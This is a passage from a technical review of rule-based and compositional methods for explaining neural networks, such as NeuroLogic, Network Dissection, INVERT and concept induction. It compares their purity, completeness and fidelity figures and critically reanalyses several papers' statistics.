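| MB-ER | 94.1% / 94.7% / 48.3 | 92.4% / 94.7% / 5.9 | 92.8% / 92.7% / 5.8 |
| MB-HIST | 88.9% / 89.4% / 30.0 | 89.4% / 89.1% / 5.2 | 90.7% / 92.0% / 3.6 |
| MAGIC | 84.6% / 87.4% / 392.2 | 84.4% / 91.5% / 7.4 | 84.6% / 90.8% / 6.0 |

NeuroLogic's clearest advantage over ECLAIRE is on MAGIC, where it reaches the same accuracy and higher fidelity with 6 clauses instead of 392. The results against CGXPLAIN are mixed. NeuroLogic has lower accuracy, lower fidelity and more clauses on XOR, and slightly lower fidelity on MAGIC. It was the fastest of the three on every dataset, taking 1 to 17 seconds, while CGXPLAIN took 9 to 463.

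NeuroLogic has the best figures of the three methods on MB-HIST, but all three are less accurate than always predicting the more common type of tumour. That prediction would be right 91.3% of the time, because only 8.7% of the patients have the rarer type.

Geng and colleagues also report much shorter clauses than the other methods, but the figures don't seem comparable. They give an average clause length of 1,513 for ECLAIRE on the MAGIC dataset, which has only ten features. A clause without redundant conditions can therefore have at most 20 conditions, a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Dividing 1,513 by the 392 clauses gives 3.9, which suggests that 1,513 is the length of the whole rule. NeuroLogic's figure of 3.6 appears to be an average per clause.

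If CGXPLAIN's figures are also totals, its rules are shorter than NeuroLogic's on two of the four datasets. CGXPLAIN's rules have about 10 conditions on XOR and 12 on MAGIC, compared with roughly 73 and 22 for NeuroLogic. The two are about equal on MB-ER, and NeuroLogic's rule is shorter on MB-HIST, with about 10 conditions to CGXPLAIN's 28. Each of NeuroLogic's predicates also needs a description in terms of the inputs, and it is unclear whether the counts include these descriptions.

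### Rules for an emotion classifier

The small benchmarks use small networks, but Geng and colleagues also applied NeuroLogic to DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and 66 million parameters. They used a version trained to label tweets as anger, joy, optimism or sadness. They chose 15 neurons per class in each layer and wrote a separate set of rules for each layer.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
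|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rules | 38.9% | 43.7% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 78.9% | 80.6% |

Their average "purity" sum rose from about 1.1 in the early layers, barely above a useless neuron's score, to 1.8 in the late ones. The top five neurons per class were often enough. In the first two layers, adding more could lower accuracy because the extra neurons were noisier. Few of the shortened clauses contained a negation, so most of the evidence for an emotion came from neurons that fire rather than neurons that stay off.

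The rules for the last layer have almost the same accuracy as the network, 80.58% against 80.59%. The two could still disagree on nearly 39% of tweets, because each is wrong on about 19.4% and their errors could fall on different tweets. The rules are also long. They have 114 clauses for the four emotions, which average four to six predicates, for a total length of about 540.

Geng and colleagues examined the highest-scoring clause for sadness in each layer. In the first two layers, masking common words such as "the" and "of" turned the clause off most often. Words like "sad" and "depression" began to have this effect in the middle layers, and by the last layer nearly all the words that did were sad ones, including "lost" and "nightmare".

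These words describe sad tweets much less accurately than the neurons do. Used as a keyword rule, they had an F1 of 0.499 for sadness, so purity or completeness was below 0.5. EmoLex, an existing dictionary of emotional words, did worse, with an F1 of 0.297. Some groundings are also based on little evidence. One neuron in the fifth layer has a sum of 1.82 for joy, but its only listed grounding is the word "today" at the start of a sentence, based on a single flip.

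### Association rules over activations

Long before NeuroLogic, researchers were searching for combinations of neurons that indicate a class. In *Mining Mid-level Visual Patterns with Deep CNN Activations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2015) borrowed a method that shops use to find products customers buy together. They cut images into patches and treated each patch as a shopping basket. The items in each basket were the 20 most active of the 4,096 units in one layer of an image network, plus a label for whether the patch came from an image of the target class.

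An association rule then has the form "units 3, 100 and 4,096 → car". Its support is the share of patches in which all three units are among the top 20, and its confidence is the share of those patches that come from car images. Support is thus coverage and confidence is purity. Completeness follows from the two:

completeness = support × confidence / base rate

Li and colleagues required a support of at least 0.01%, with a minimum confidence between 30% and 80% depending on the dataset and network. If 5% of patches came from car images, a rule with a support of 0.01% and a confidence of 80% would have a completeness of 0.16%. Such rules pick out small, consistent groups of patches, like wheels seen from one side, so describing a whole class takes many rules.

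The search algorithm, Apriori, first counts how often each item occurs and discards the rare ones. It extends the remaining items to pairs, discards the rare pairs, and continues with larger sets. Discarding a rare set is safe because adding another unit with AND can't increase support. Searching about 200,000 patches took 23 seconds.

The search used only the identities of the top 20 units, not their activations. In a test on 67 kinds of indoor scene, a classifier that used all the activations had an accuracy of 65.2%, and one that used only the identities of the top 20 units had 59.2%. Including the activations of those 20 units as well gave 56.3%, so most of the useful information seems to be in which units are most active.

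Li and colleagues merged similar patterns into 50 detectors per class and used them to classify photographs of 20 kinds of object. They reached a mean average precision (precision averaged over thresholds and then over classes) of 87.3%, compared with 79.6% for a classifier that used the network's activations for the whole image. The gain came from the merged detectors, which use weighted sums of activations. Counting the original AND patterns in each image worked considerably less well.

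Some patterns detected an object's surroundings instead of the object. Of the top 20 detectors for boats, 35% responded mainly to the background, such as a coastline. A rule can be pure because it detects the background, and still fail on a boat in a car park.

### Rules between layers

In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) looked for rules that link groups of neurons in different layers. Their method, ExplaiNN, starts at the output layer and works backwards, so a rule might run from the classes "dog" and "wolf" to a group of neurons in the layer before. Further rules can link that group to neurons in earlier layers.

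These rules start from the classes, so the confidence of "dog → these neurons" measures the neurons' completeness as a description of dogs, not their purity.

Each side of a rule has a group of units and a minimum number that must be active. A minimum of one makes the group an OR, and a minimum equal to the group's size makes it an AND. Values in between allow for noise and can express a vote, such as "at least four of these six neurons are active", without a long OR of ANDs.

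Like SSD++, ExplaiNN scores a set of rules by its description length, but its rules must encode the neurons' on-off values as well as the classes. Scoring every possible rule is infeasible because even ten classes and 20 neurons allow over a billion. The search starts with no links between neurons, then adds rules for single neurons and merges rules with similar left sides, as long as the total description length falls. Fischer and colleagues report that the rules revealed both traits shared by several classes and traits specific to one. The groups of neurons in the rules also showed which neurons to visualise together.

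INSIDE-GNN, the method that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues used to find activation rules in graph neural networks, also looks for rules that work well as a set, so each accepted rule lowers the score of rules that repeat it. For example, if an accepted rule raised the expected probability of a pattern in one graph from 0.34 to 0.90, finding that pattern there again would be worth 0.15 bits instead of 1.56. The "fidelity" reported for this method concerns explanations of single decisions and isn't comparable with the agreement rates above.

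### Rules that a solver can prove

Every purity so far is an estimate from a sample of inputs. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that can sometimes prove that a rule has no exceptions within a region of possible inputs. In each rule, conditions on the neurons of one layer, joined with AND, imply a property of the output, such as "the network answers 5".

Prophecy trains a decision tree on the activations and keeps only the paths whose leaves have no exceptions in the training data. Its rules are therefore pure on that data by construction, whereas NeuroLogic's full list of patterns is built to be complete. The completeness of Prophecy's rules varies widely. For a network that reads handwritten digits, one rule for the digit 2 had a purity of 95% and a completeness of 18% on new images, while a rule for the digit 5 had a purity of 100% and a completeness of 78%.

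To prove a rule, Prophecy takes the training images that satisfy it and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and each neuron in the layer. These limits define a region that contains many images nobody has tested. A solver called Marabou searches this region for an image on which another digit gets a higher score than the digit 5. If Marabou shows that no such image exists for any of the nine other digits, the rule is proved for the whole region. If the search finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy tries again with a smaller region.

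The proof for the digit 5 took 15 seconds. But that rule uses the network's last layer, which has ten neurons, one per digit. It mostly requires a high score for 5 and lower scores for the other digits, so it tells us little about how the network recognises a 5. The rule for the digit 2 used an earlier layer with 32 neurons. In 20 minutes, the solver ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the other three.

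Even a complete proof establishes only purity with respect to the network's answers. It doesn't show that the images are actually of a 5, or how many of the images that the network classifies as 5 don't satisfy the rule.

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a much larger model, which was classifying images as cars or trucks. They looked for rules that predict whether CLIP's answer is right, using 263,168 activations from one layer but only 497 images. The rule for right answers had 100% purity and 92% completeness on the training images, but 67% purity and 69% completeness on the test images.

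The test results for these rules are no better than chance, although Gopinath and colleagues see potential in them. The reported percentages imply that the test set contained 100 right answers and 49 wrong ones, a base rate of 67%. The rule covered 103 images, of which 69 (67%) were right answers, so its purity matched the base rate. With over 500 activations for every image, a tree can easily find conditions that separate the training images by luck.

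### Rules with readable predicates

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate grounding step by using predicates that already have names. It examines language models given extra training for tasks such as spotting spam. At each position in a text, the Jacobian lens translates the model's internal state into scores for the words in its vocabulary. If "amazing" is among the three highest-scoring words at any position in the chosen layers, the predicate "amazing" is true for that text. The predicates therefore describe combinations of neurons.

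J-Miner discards words that reveal the class, such as "spam", and ranks the others by the absolute value of *c* − *f*. This ranking is almost the same as NeuroLogic's, but its target set is the texts that the model puts in a class, whatever their true labels. It also ignores the sign of the difference, so a predicate that is mostly false for the class can rank highly and contribute through NOT. J-Miner keeps the top 16 predicates, then searches for the highest-fidelity formula of up to five predicates.

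Gao and colleagues tested the formulas on six tasks with two classes each. For comparison, they built weighted scores from the 16 most informative words in the texts.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Formula's fidelity | Formula's accuracy | Fidelity using words in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 92.3% |
| Formality | 94.8% | 94.0% | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| Toxicity | 85.5% | 89.5% | 84.3% | 61.0% |
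| Film reviews | 94.5% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 69.8% |
| Sentiment | 90.5% | 81.8% | 80.7% | 62.3% |
| Sarcasm | 88.8% | 69.3% | 68.8% | 66.3% |

Average fidelity was 86%, which is high for formulas with at most five predicates. The exception was sarcasm, where the formula agreed with the model on only 69% of texts. A baseline that always gave the model's more common answer would have agreed on 55%.

A weighted sum of all 16 predicates did somewhat better, with an average fidelity of 88.8%. Even a single predicate reached 76.7%. A weighted sum can include weak evidence that a short formula has to leave out, but 16 weights are harder to understand than five conditions.

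The model's mistakes are a stricter test of whether a rule follows the model or only the labels. The model made 281 mistakes across the six tasks, and the weighted sums repeated 66% of them. Gao and colleagues then kept the same predicates but fitted the weights to the true labels, and the new sums still repeated 64%. So the choice of predicates seems to explain most of the shared mistakes, and fitting the weights to the model's answers seems to add little.

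The names of the predicates can be misleading. On average, the named word appeared in the text in only about 10% of the cases where its predicate was true. For the review "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the predicate "amazing" was true because of the word "soooo". The formula still correctly classified the review as negative, because a positive classification required "bad" and "worse" to be false. In the formula, NOT means only that the lens didn't rank the word in the top three.

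High fidelity doesn't require correct predicate values either. Gao and colleagues trained a small text model to predict the 16 true-or-false values directly from the text and fed its predictions into the same weighted sums. All 16 values were correct for only 18% of texts, yet fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. A second version, also trained on the original model's answers, predicted the values less accurately but reached 93.3% fidelity. Most of its errors moved the weighted sum towards the original model's answer.

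## How can a formula over named concepts describe one neuron?

J-Miner's formulas use named predicates to describe classes. They can describe one neuron if the target set is the inputs on which that neuron fires. Purity is then the share of inputs satisfying the formula that also make the neuron fire, and completeness is the share of inputs making the neuron fire that also satisfy the formula.

### One label per neuron

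The first methods gave each neuron a single label. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged several collections of annotated photographs into a probing dataset, Broden, with labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. A convolutional neuron's grid of activations is coarser than the photograph, so they enlarged it to the same size and marked the pixels with the top 0.5% of activations. They compared these pixels with the labelled regions for 1,197 concepts and chose the concept with the highest intersection over union (IoU). If that IoU was above 0.04, they counted the neuron as a detector of the concept.

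They also asked people whether each label described most of the 15 image patches that activated the neuron most strongly. They tested only neurons whose descriptions people had already agreed on. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early neurons respond to. Oikarinen and colleagues later pointed out that a test like this measures only completeness.

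Labelling single neurons makes sense only if concepts line up with them. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 neurons of one layer, which turned each unit into a weighted sum of all the original ones. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it and leave the network's answers unchanged. But the number of distinct concepts detected by at least one unit fell by 80%. In this network, at least, training had aligned some concepts with individual neurons.

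### From labels to formulas

Mu and Andreas kept the 0.5% threshold and the IoU score but replaced the single label with a formula. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. They used a beam search of width ten to look for formulas over 1,105 concepts.

The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little. For the sports-field neuron whose single label was "bullring", IoU rose from 0.05 with one concept to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten.

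Longer formulas also separated neurons that had shared a label. With one concept each, 15 neurons were all labelled "pool table". The share of labels that belonged to a single neuron rose from 42% with one concept to 97% with three. Mu and Andreas see this as a sign that neurons are specialised, but it is weak evidence because there are billions of possible three-concept formulas, so two neurons that differ only slightly will usually get different ones.

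They inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 88 (69%) meaningful and the other 40 (31%) polysemantic. Of the meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as several kinds of tower or several things found in bathrooms. Another 28 responded to a visual pattern that the words didn't name, such as vertical rails. The other ten responded to a special case of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

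### Why unrelated concepts raise the score

A person had to make this judgement because IoU doesn't depend on whether the concepts in a formula are related in meaning. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 pixels. The concept "cat" covers 1,000 pixels, and the neuron fires on 150 of them, so the IoU is 150/1,850, or 0.081. The concept "car" covers 800 other pixels, and the neuron fires on 100 of them. The formula "cat OR car" therefore has an IoU of 250/2,550, or 0.098. Adding "car" raises completeness from 0.15 to 0.25 and lowers purity from 0.15 to 0.14. If the second concept were "dog", with the same pixel counts, all these figures would be the same, but the formula would suggest one idea (pets) instead of two.

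A low score is easy to raise with such additions. At an IoU of 0.081, one new pixel where the neuron fires makes up for twelve where it doesn't. A search with a limit of ten concepts will therefore often use all ten, so the length of a formula is weak evidence of how many things a neuron responds to.

### How low the scores are

An average IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.18, and the 0.04 cut-off for calling a neuron a detector corresponds to an F1 of 0.08. Even the examples that Bau and colleagues display on their project's website have IoUs of only about 0.09 to 0.29.

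La Rosa and colleagues measured purity and completeness separately for formulas of up to three concepts, on the same kind of network and with the same threshold. Average purity was 0.18, meaning that the neuron didn't fire on 82% of the pixels that matched its formula. Average completeness was 0.15, meaning that 85% of the pixels on which the neuron fired lay outside the formula. These figures are still far better than chance. With a base rate of 0.5%, a purity of 0.18 is 36 times what a random set of pixels would have.

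Part of the shortfall in purity comes from counting pixels. A neuron may detect a bed but fire strongly only on the pillow, and the rest of the bed then counts as a mistake. Counting images is more lenient, and on average the neuron fired somewhere inside the matching region in 53% of the images that contained one. The threshold also limits IoU, to at most 0.05 in the earlier example of a neuron that detects sky.

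Low completeness is the more serious problem, and counting images doesn't help. Of the images in which a neuron fired this strongly, the formula overlapped at all with the firing in only 14%, leaving the other 86% unexplained.

### Well-described neurons and the network's accuracy

Mu and Andreas also asked whether the network is more accurate when neurons with good descriptions are active. For each neuron, they measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated it. In the image network, accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with a higher IoU, with a correlation of 0.31.

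They repeated the test on a language network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The predicates were mostly words and parts of speech in either sentence, and four others described how many words the sentences share. This time the correlation was −0.60, so the network was less accurate when its best-described neurons were active.

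Their explanation is that one vocabulary suits its task better than the other. Objects and their parts are good evidence for the kind of scene a photograph shows, but single words are poor evidence for whether one sentence follows from another. If a short formula over words describes a neuron well, the neuron has probably learned a shortcut, such as treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. Mu and Andreas tested some of these shortcuts by changing the inputs. As this explanation would predict, the positive correlation grew as formulas got longer, while the negative one was clearest for short formulas.

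IoU scores for the language network need extra care because its neurons fire whenever their activation is above zero, which can be very often. A formula that is true of every input has an IoU equal to the fraction of inputs on which the neuron fires. One neuron had an IoU of 0.586, far above the others Mu and Andreas show, but they marked its meaning as "unclear". Its formula requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Nearly every pair of sentences meets those conditions, so the high score probably reflects how often the neuron fires.

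### Searching for the best formula

Scores could be low because beam search misses better formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin tested this with an algorithm guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU. It searches formulas built by adding one new concept at a time with OR, AND or AND NOT, up to a fixed length.

The algorithm computes upper and lower bounds on a formula's IoU. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels. A formula covers 40 of them (hits) and 60 pixels where the neuron doesn't fire (mistakes), and a new concept has 30 hits and 50 mistakes. Joining the two with OR gives between 40 and 70 hits, depending on how much they overlap, and between 60 and 110 mistakes. The union is the 100 firing pixels plus the mistakes, so the new IoU lies between 40/210 = 0.19 and 70/160 = 0.44. If the search already has a formula with an IoU of 0.45, it can discard this one without evaluating it on any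 images.

The result is uncertain because labels can overlap. If no pixel had two labels, the new formula would have exactly 70 hits and 110 mistakes, for an IoU of 0.33. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore count pixels with one label separately from pixels with several, and need bounds only for those with several. They also bound the IoU of any longer formula that could be built from the current one, by assuming that the next concepts added will be the most helpful ones in the dataset.

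The search always continues with the formula that has the highest upper bound on its score. It starts with rough bounds computed from totals over the whole dataset and refines them image by image only for promising candidates. When no remaining candidate has an upper bound above the best score found, that score is the optimum.

The table gives the average time per neuron for formulas of up to three concepts, on 50 neurons of a ResNet. The beam searches have a width of five.

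| Concepts | Optimal search | Ordinary beam search | Beam search using the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, never overlapping | 0.08 s | 2.8 s | 0.17 s |
| 847, never overlapping | 91 s | 450 s | 12 s |
| 1,198, often overlapping | 5,768 s | 5,929 s | 123 s |

In the hardest setting, the optimal search estimated the IoU of about 100 million candidate formulas but computed it exactly for only 47. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that scoring every formula would take about 400 million hours. At 5,768 seconds (1.6 hours) per neuron, one machine would still need over a month to process a layer of 512 neurons in turn. The search is even slower for neurons that match no concept well, since many formulas then have similar bounds, and for text, where nearly every input has several labels.

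With overlapping concepts, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal search for 9% of neurons in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. Some of these formulas had the same IoU as the optimum, so beam search missed a higher score for roughly 7%, 23% and 28% of neurons. Among neurons with different formulas, optimal search raised the average IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet, 0.046 to 0.049 in the AlexNet and 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet. Beam search's failure to find the best formula therefore can't explain why the scores are so low.

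Formulas with the same IoU can give different impressions of a neuron. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so this was never tested. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same cover, and therefore the same purity and completeness, but doesn't suggest this untested exception.

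### Weaker activations

If a neuron responds strongly to street markets and weakly to buildings in general, a formula fitted to the top 0.5% of its activations will describe only the markets. La Rosa and colleagues' method, clustered compositional explanations, can find both by describing several ranges of activation separately. It uses k-means, which groups similar numbers, to divide the neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searches for the formula with the highest IoU in each. Using more than five ranges mostly produced repeated formulas.

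Five searches per neuron would be slow, so they also sped up beam search by estimating each candidate formula's IoU from the sizes of the labelled regions and from boxes drawn around and inside them. In a test on the strongest activations, this cut the number of formulas that needed an exact IoU from about 40,000 to 129 per neuron, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes.

The paper uses "activation coverage" for completeness and "detection accuracy" for purity. The table's last column gives the share of ranges with uninformative default formulas, which La Rosa and colleagues measured on 128 neurons.

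| Activations | IoU | Completeness | Purity | Default formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |
| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | – |

The weakest activations have the best scores and the least informative formulas. A typical formula is "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across neurons. La Rosa and colleagues found similar formulas in every activation range of untrained networks, which have learned nothing. A common target set and a broad formula are enough to produce a high IoU. If activations are unrelated to colour, the purity of a colour formula equals the base rate, so the score of 0.34 may only reflect that about a third of all pixels fall in the weakest range.

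The top three ranges are more informative. Range 5 has about the same purity and IoU as the top 0.5% but higher completeness, and completeness is higher still in ranges 3 and 4. Neurons often responded to general things such as buildings or sky at lower activations and to more specific objects at higher ones. The weaker activations also tended to surround the object that caused the strongest ones. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings, while another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

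La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range of activations, though they caution that these judgements are subjective. Mu and Andreas's figure for the strongest activations was 31%. The higher figure doesn't show that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones, because examining five ranges gives five chances to find unrelated concepts. If each range had an independent 31% chance of containing some, 84% of neurons would have at least one such range.

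We can also divide a neuron's behaviour by meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron in a language model as a mixture of groups and explains each group separately in ordinary language. This suits a neuron that fires equally strongly for unrelated reasons, because dividing its behaviour by activation strength could not separate those reasons.

### Labels for whole images

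Outlining every concept in every photograph takes a lot of work, and many neurons produce one number per image instead of a grid. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, introduced INVERT, which needs only labels for whole images. If a neuron has a grid of activations, INVERT averages them into one number. It scores each formula by AUC, which requires no activation threshold and measures the chance that a matching image activates the neuron more than a non-matching one. It uses beam search to look for the formula with the highest score.

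Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories from WordNet, a database of word relationships. The highest AUC usually belonged to a single class, which covers only 0.1% of the images. To get broader descriptions, they required each formula to cover a minimum share of the images, which they set as high as 1%. AUC then fell, though longer formulas recovered some of the loss. They call this a trade-off between simplicity and precision, by which they mean AUC, not purity.

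A narrow formula can have a very high AUC and still miss most of what a neuron does. Suppose a class has 50 images, 500 other images activate the neuron more than any of these 50, and the remaining 49,450 activate it less. The AUC for the class is 0.99. If the threshold is just low enough to include all 50 class images, the neuron fires on 550 images. The class label then has a purity of 1 but a completeness of only 50/550, or 0.09.

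INVERT also tests whether a formula's AUC is statistically significant. AUC is a rescaled Mann–Whitney statistic, which is a standard way to test whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. A formula that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. The p-value is the probability of getting an AUC at least as far from 0.5 as the observed one if the formula and the neuron were unrelated. In one example, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels for the same neuron all had p-values below 0.005.

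These p-values need to be corrected for the size of the search, as in subgroup discovery. If a neuron responds to nothing in particular, about 74 of 1,473 candidate labels would pass a 5% cut-off by chance.

Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Network Dissection on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. For three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of neurons, and Network Dissection for 19% to 20%. The comparison favored INVERT because these neurons produce one number per image, so Network Dissection had no activation map to compare with a concept's outline. On two networks that label every pixel, the methods were close, with 98.8% against 95.1% on one and 95.2% each on the other. INVERT needed only whole-image labels for these neurons, not outlines.

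### Letting the user choose the concepts

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* uses a segmentation model, a network that divides an image into labelled regions, to outline concepts that the user names. Users can group their concepts into sets, such as bird species and body parts. Within each set, the model assigns every pixel the concept that fits it best. The method then divides activations into five ranges and searches for formulas in the same way as La Rosa and colleagues.

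The generated outlines caused no clear loss of quality on a scene network where human outlines were also available. For the strongest activations, completeness was 0.21 with generated outlines and 0.18 with human ones, and purity was 0.14 with both. However, the formulas often differed, and for these activations the two versions shared only 56% of their concepts.

A network trained to recognise bird species is a better test of the method's purpose, since the paper had no human outlines for its photographs. Alternatives included annotated photographs of ordinary scenes and a segmentation model with a fixed list of labels. The figures are for the strongest activations.

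| Source of the outlines | IoU | Completeness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on scene photographs | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| Model with fixed labels | 0.029 | 0.674 | 0.033 |
| Model with the user's labels | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.131 |

The fixed labels produced formulas such as "bird" or "animal". In photographs of birds, these cover most of what any neuron responds to, so completeness is high. They also cover much that the neuron doesn't respond to, so purity is very low. The scene photographs led to labels like "pool table" and "car", which are irrelevant to identifying birds.

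In a study, 100 participants rated how many of a formula's concepts appeared in the regions where the neuron fired, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The fixed labels scored 3.8 and the user's labels 3.3, since a label like "bird" applies to every picture when all of them show birds. When asked how relevant the concepts were to the task, the participants gave the user's labels 4.3 and the fixed labels 2.6.

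Users can also add concepts after seeing the results. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but the dataset had no such label, and the best formula consisted of terms like "trade name". After the user added the missing concepts, the search included them and IoU rose. A suggestion that doesn't fit the neuron does no harm, because the search will choose other concepts, but trying more suggestions makes it more likely that one will fit by chance.

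The segmentation model makes mistakes, such as labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines. The search compares the neuron with the generated outlines, so it treats these mistakes as correct. Users also can't name a concept they have no word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that concepts that matter to a model but don't fit neatly into human categories remain underexplored.

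### Two million concepts from Wikipedia

Concept induction starts with a very large vocabulary instead. It takes a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples and a hierarchy of concepts, and searches for a logical expression that is true of all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018) presents ECII, a program that speeds up this search by restricting the form of the expressions. An expression consists of one or more parts joined by OR. Each part names one concept and may exclude others, as in "vehicle AND NOT (bus OR lorry)".

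Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, applied ECII to a layer of 64 neurons in a network that recognises ten kinds of scene. Their hierarchy contained about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. For each neuron, the positive examples were images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples were those that activated it to at most 20%. They linked each image to the hierarchy through the names of the objects in it. Only concepts that matched one of these objects, or a broader category that included one, could help, so the usable vocabulary was much smaller than 2 million. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) has since applied the approach to image networks used in agriculture.

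ECII's score, which the paper calls "coverage", is the share of positive and negative examples that an expression classifies correctly. This is accuracy, which is often misleading for rare targets. The expression "paper towels AND jar" scored 0.999 for one neuron, but when Dalal and colleagues collected 87 new images that matched it, none activated the neuron.

They therefore tested every label on new images from Google. Fourteen of the 64 neurons never fired. Labels for 20 of the other 50 passed, meaning that at least 80% of the matching images activated the neuron.

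A label's purity is the share of matching images that activate the neuron. Dalal and colleagues call it recall because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept. They also report how often the neuron fires on images collected for other labels. A high rate is a sign of low completeness, because much of the neuron's firing is then unrelated to the label. The test for confirming a label does not use this second rate, so it tests only purity.

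Completeness also depends on how common the concept is, just as the purity of a class description depends on the base rate. The same formula applies, with the share of images that match the label as the base rate. The table gives the results for four confirmed labels. If 50 labels were equally common, each would have a share of 2%.

| Label | Fires on matching images (purity) | Fires on other images | Completeness if 2% match | Completeness if 50% match |
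|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open fireplace AND coffee table | 89% | 16% | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Crosswalk | 89% | 29% | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Skyscraper | 99% | 70% | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Central reservation (the strip between carriageways) | 96% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.53 |

The last neuron fires on almost everything. Its label has a purity of 0.96, but its completeness barely differs from the share of images that match the label. The label also passed a significance test on further images (p < 0.00001), which shows only that the neuron is somewhat more active on central reservations than on other things.

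Dalal and colleagues misread the second rate when they treat it as an "error margin". A neuron labelled "buffet" reached 20% of its maximum on about 12% of images without a buffet, and they conclude that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12% of cases. But the 12% is a share of the images without buffets, not of the detections. If 2% of images showed a buffet and all of them activated the neuron, about 86% of its detections would still be wrong.

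The firing rates also depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. Dalal and colleagues describe this threshold in one place as 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, but elsewhere they give the same rates for any activation above zero. Only the second description fits their data. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the crosswalk neuron's maximum as 10.9. Its median activation on the final set of crosswalk images was 4.1, so most of them fell far short of 80%.

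Raising the threshold lowers purity and increases completeness. At a threshold of 4.4, which is 40% of the maximum, the crosswalk neuron fires on only 1.5% of other images. But fewer than half of the crosswalk images in the final set reach that threshold, so purity falls from 0.89 to below 0.5. If 2% of images show crosswalks, completeness rises from 0.06 to at most 0.40.

Changing the pool of images also changes the rates. The central-reservation neuron fired on 85% of the Google images collected for other labels, but on only 45% of non-matching images from the dataset of scenes that the network was trained to recognise. Its label would therefore look more complete on the second set.

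Dalal and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 suggest labels from the names of the objects in the images. It produced confirmed labels for 27 neurons, compared with 20 for concept induction, but only 14 of its labels were distinct, compared with 19 for concept induction. GPT-4 tended to suggest broad labels like "kitchen", which can be an advantage. For the crosswalk neuron, it suggested "street scene". The neuron fired on 92% of images matching that label and 30% of others, almost the same rates as for "crosswalk". Street scenes are presumably more common than crosswalks, so the broader label accounts for more of the neuron's firing with no loss of purity.

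Dalal and colleagues combined several neurons that had received the same or similar labels. One skyscraper neuron fired on 99% of skyscraper images and 55% of other images. Four such neurons fired together on 81% of skyscraper images and 13% of others. As a description of skyscrapers, the AND of the four neurons is less complete than the single neuron but much purer at any base rate, because the ratio of the two firing rates rises from 1.8 to 6.2. The network's information about skyscrapers seems to be spread over several neurons, each of which also responds to other things.

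## Do sparse autoencoder features make better building blocks?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features. Researchers train them partly to make combinations like the four skyscraper neurons unnecessary. If one feature fired on every dog and on nothing else, a formula of length one would have perfect purity and completeness. Some features come close. Others cover only part of a concept, or a slightly different concept from the one people have in mind, so formulas over features still need AND and OR.

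### One feature against one neuron

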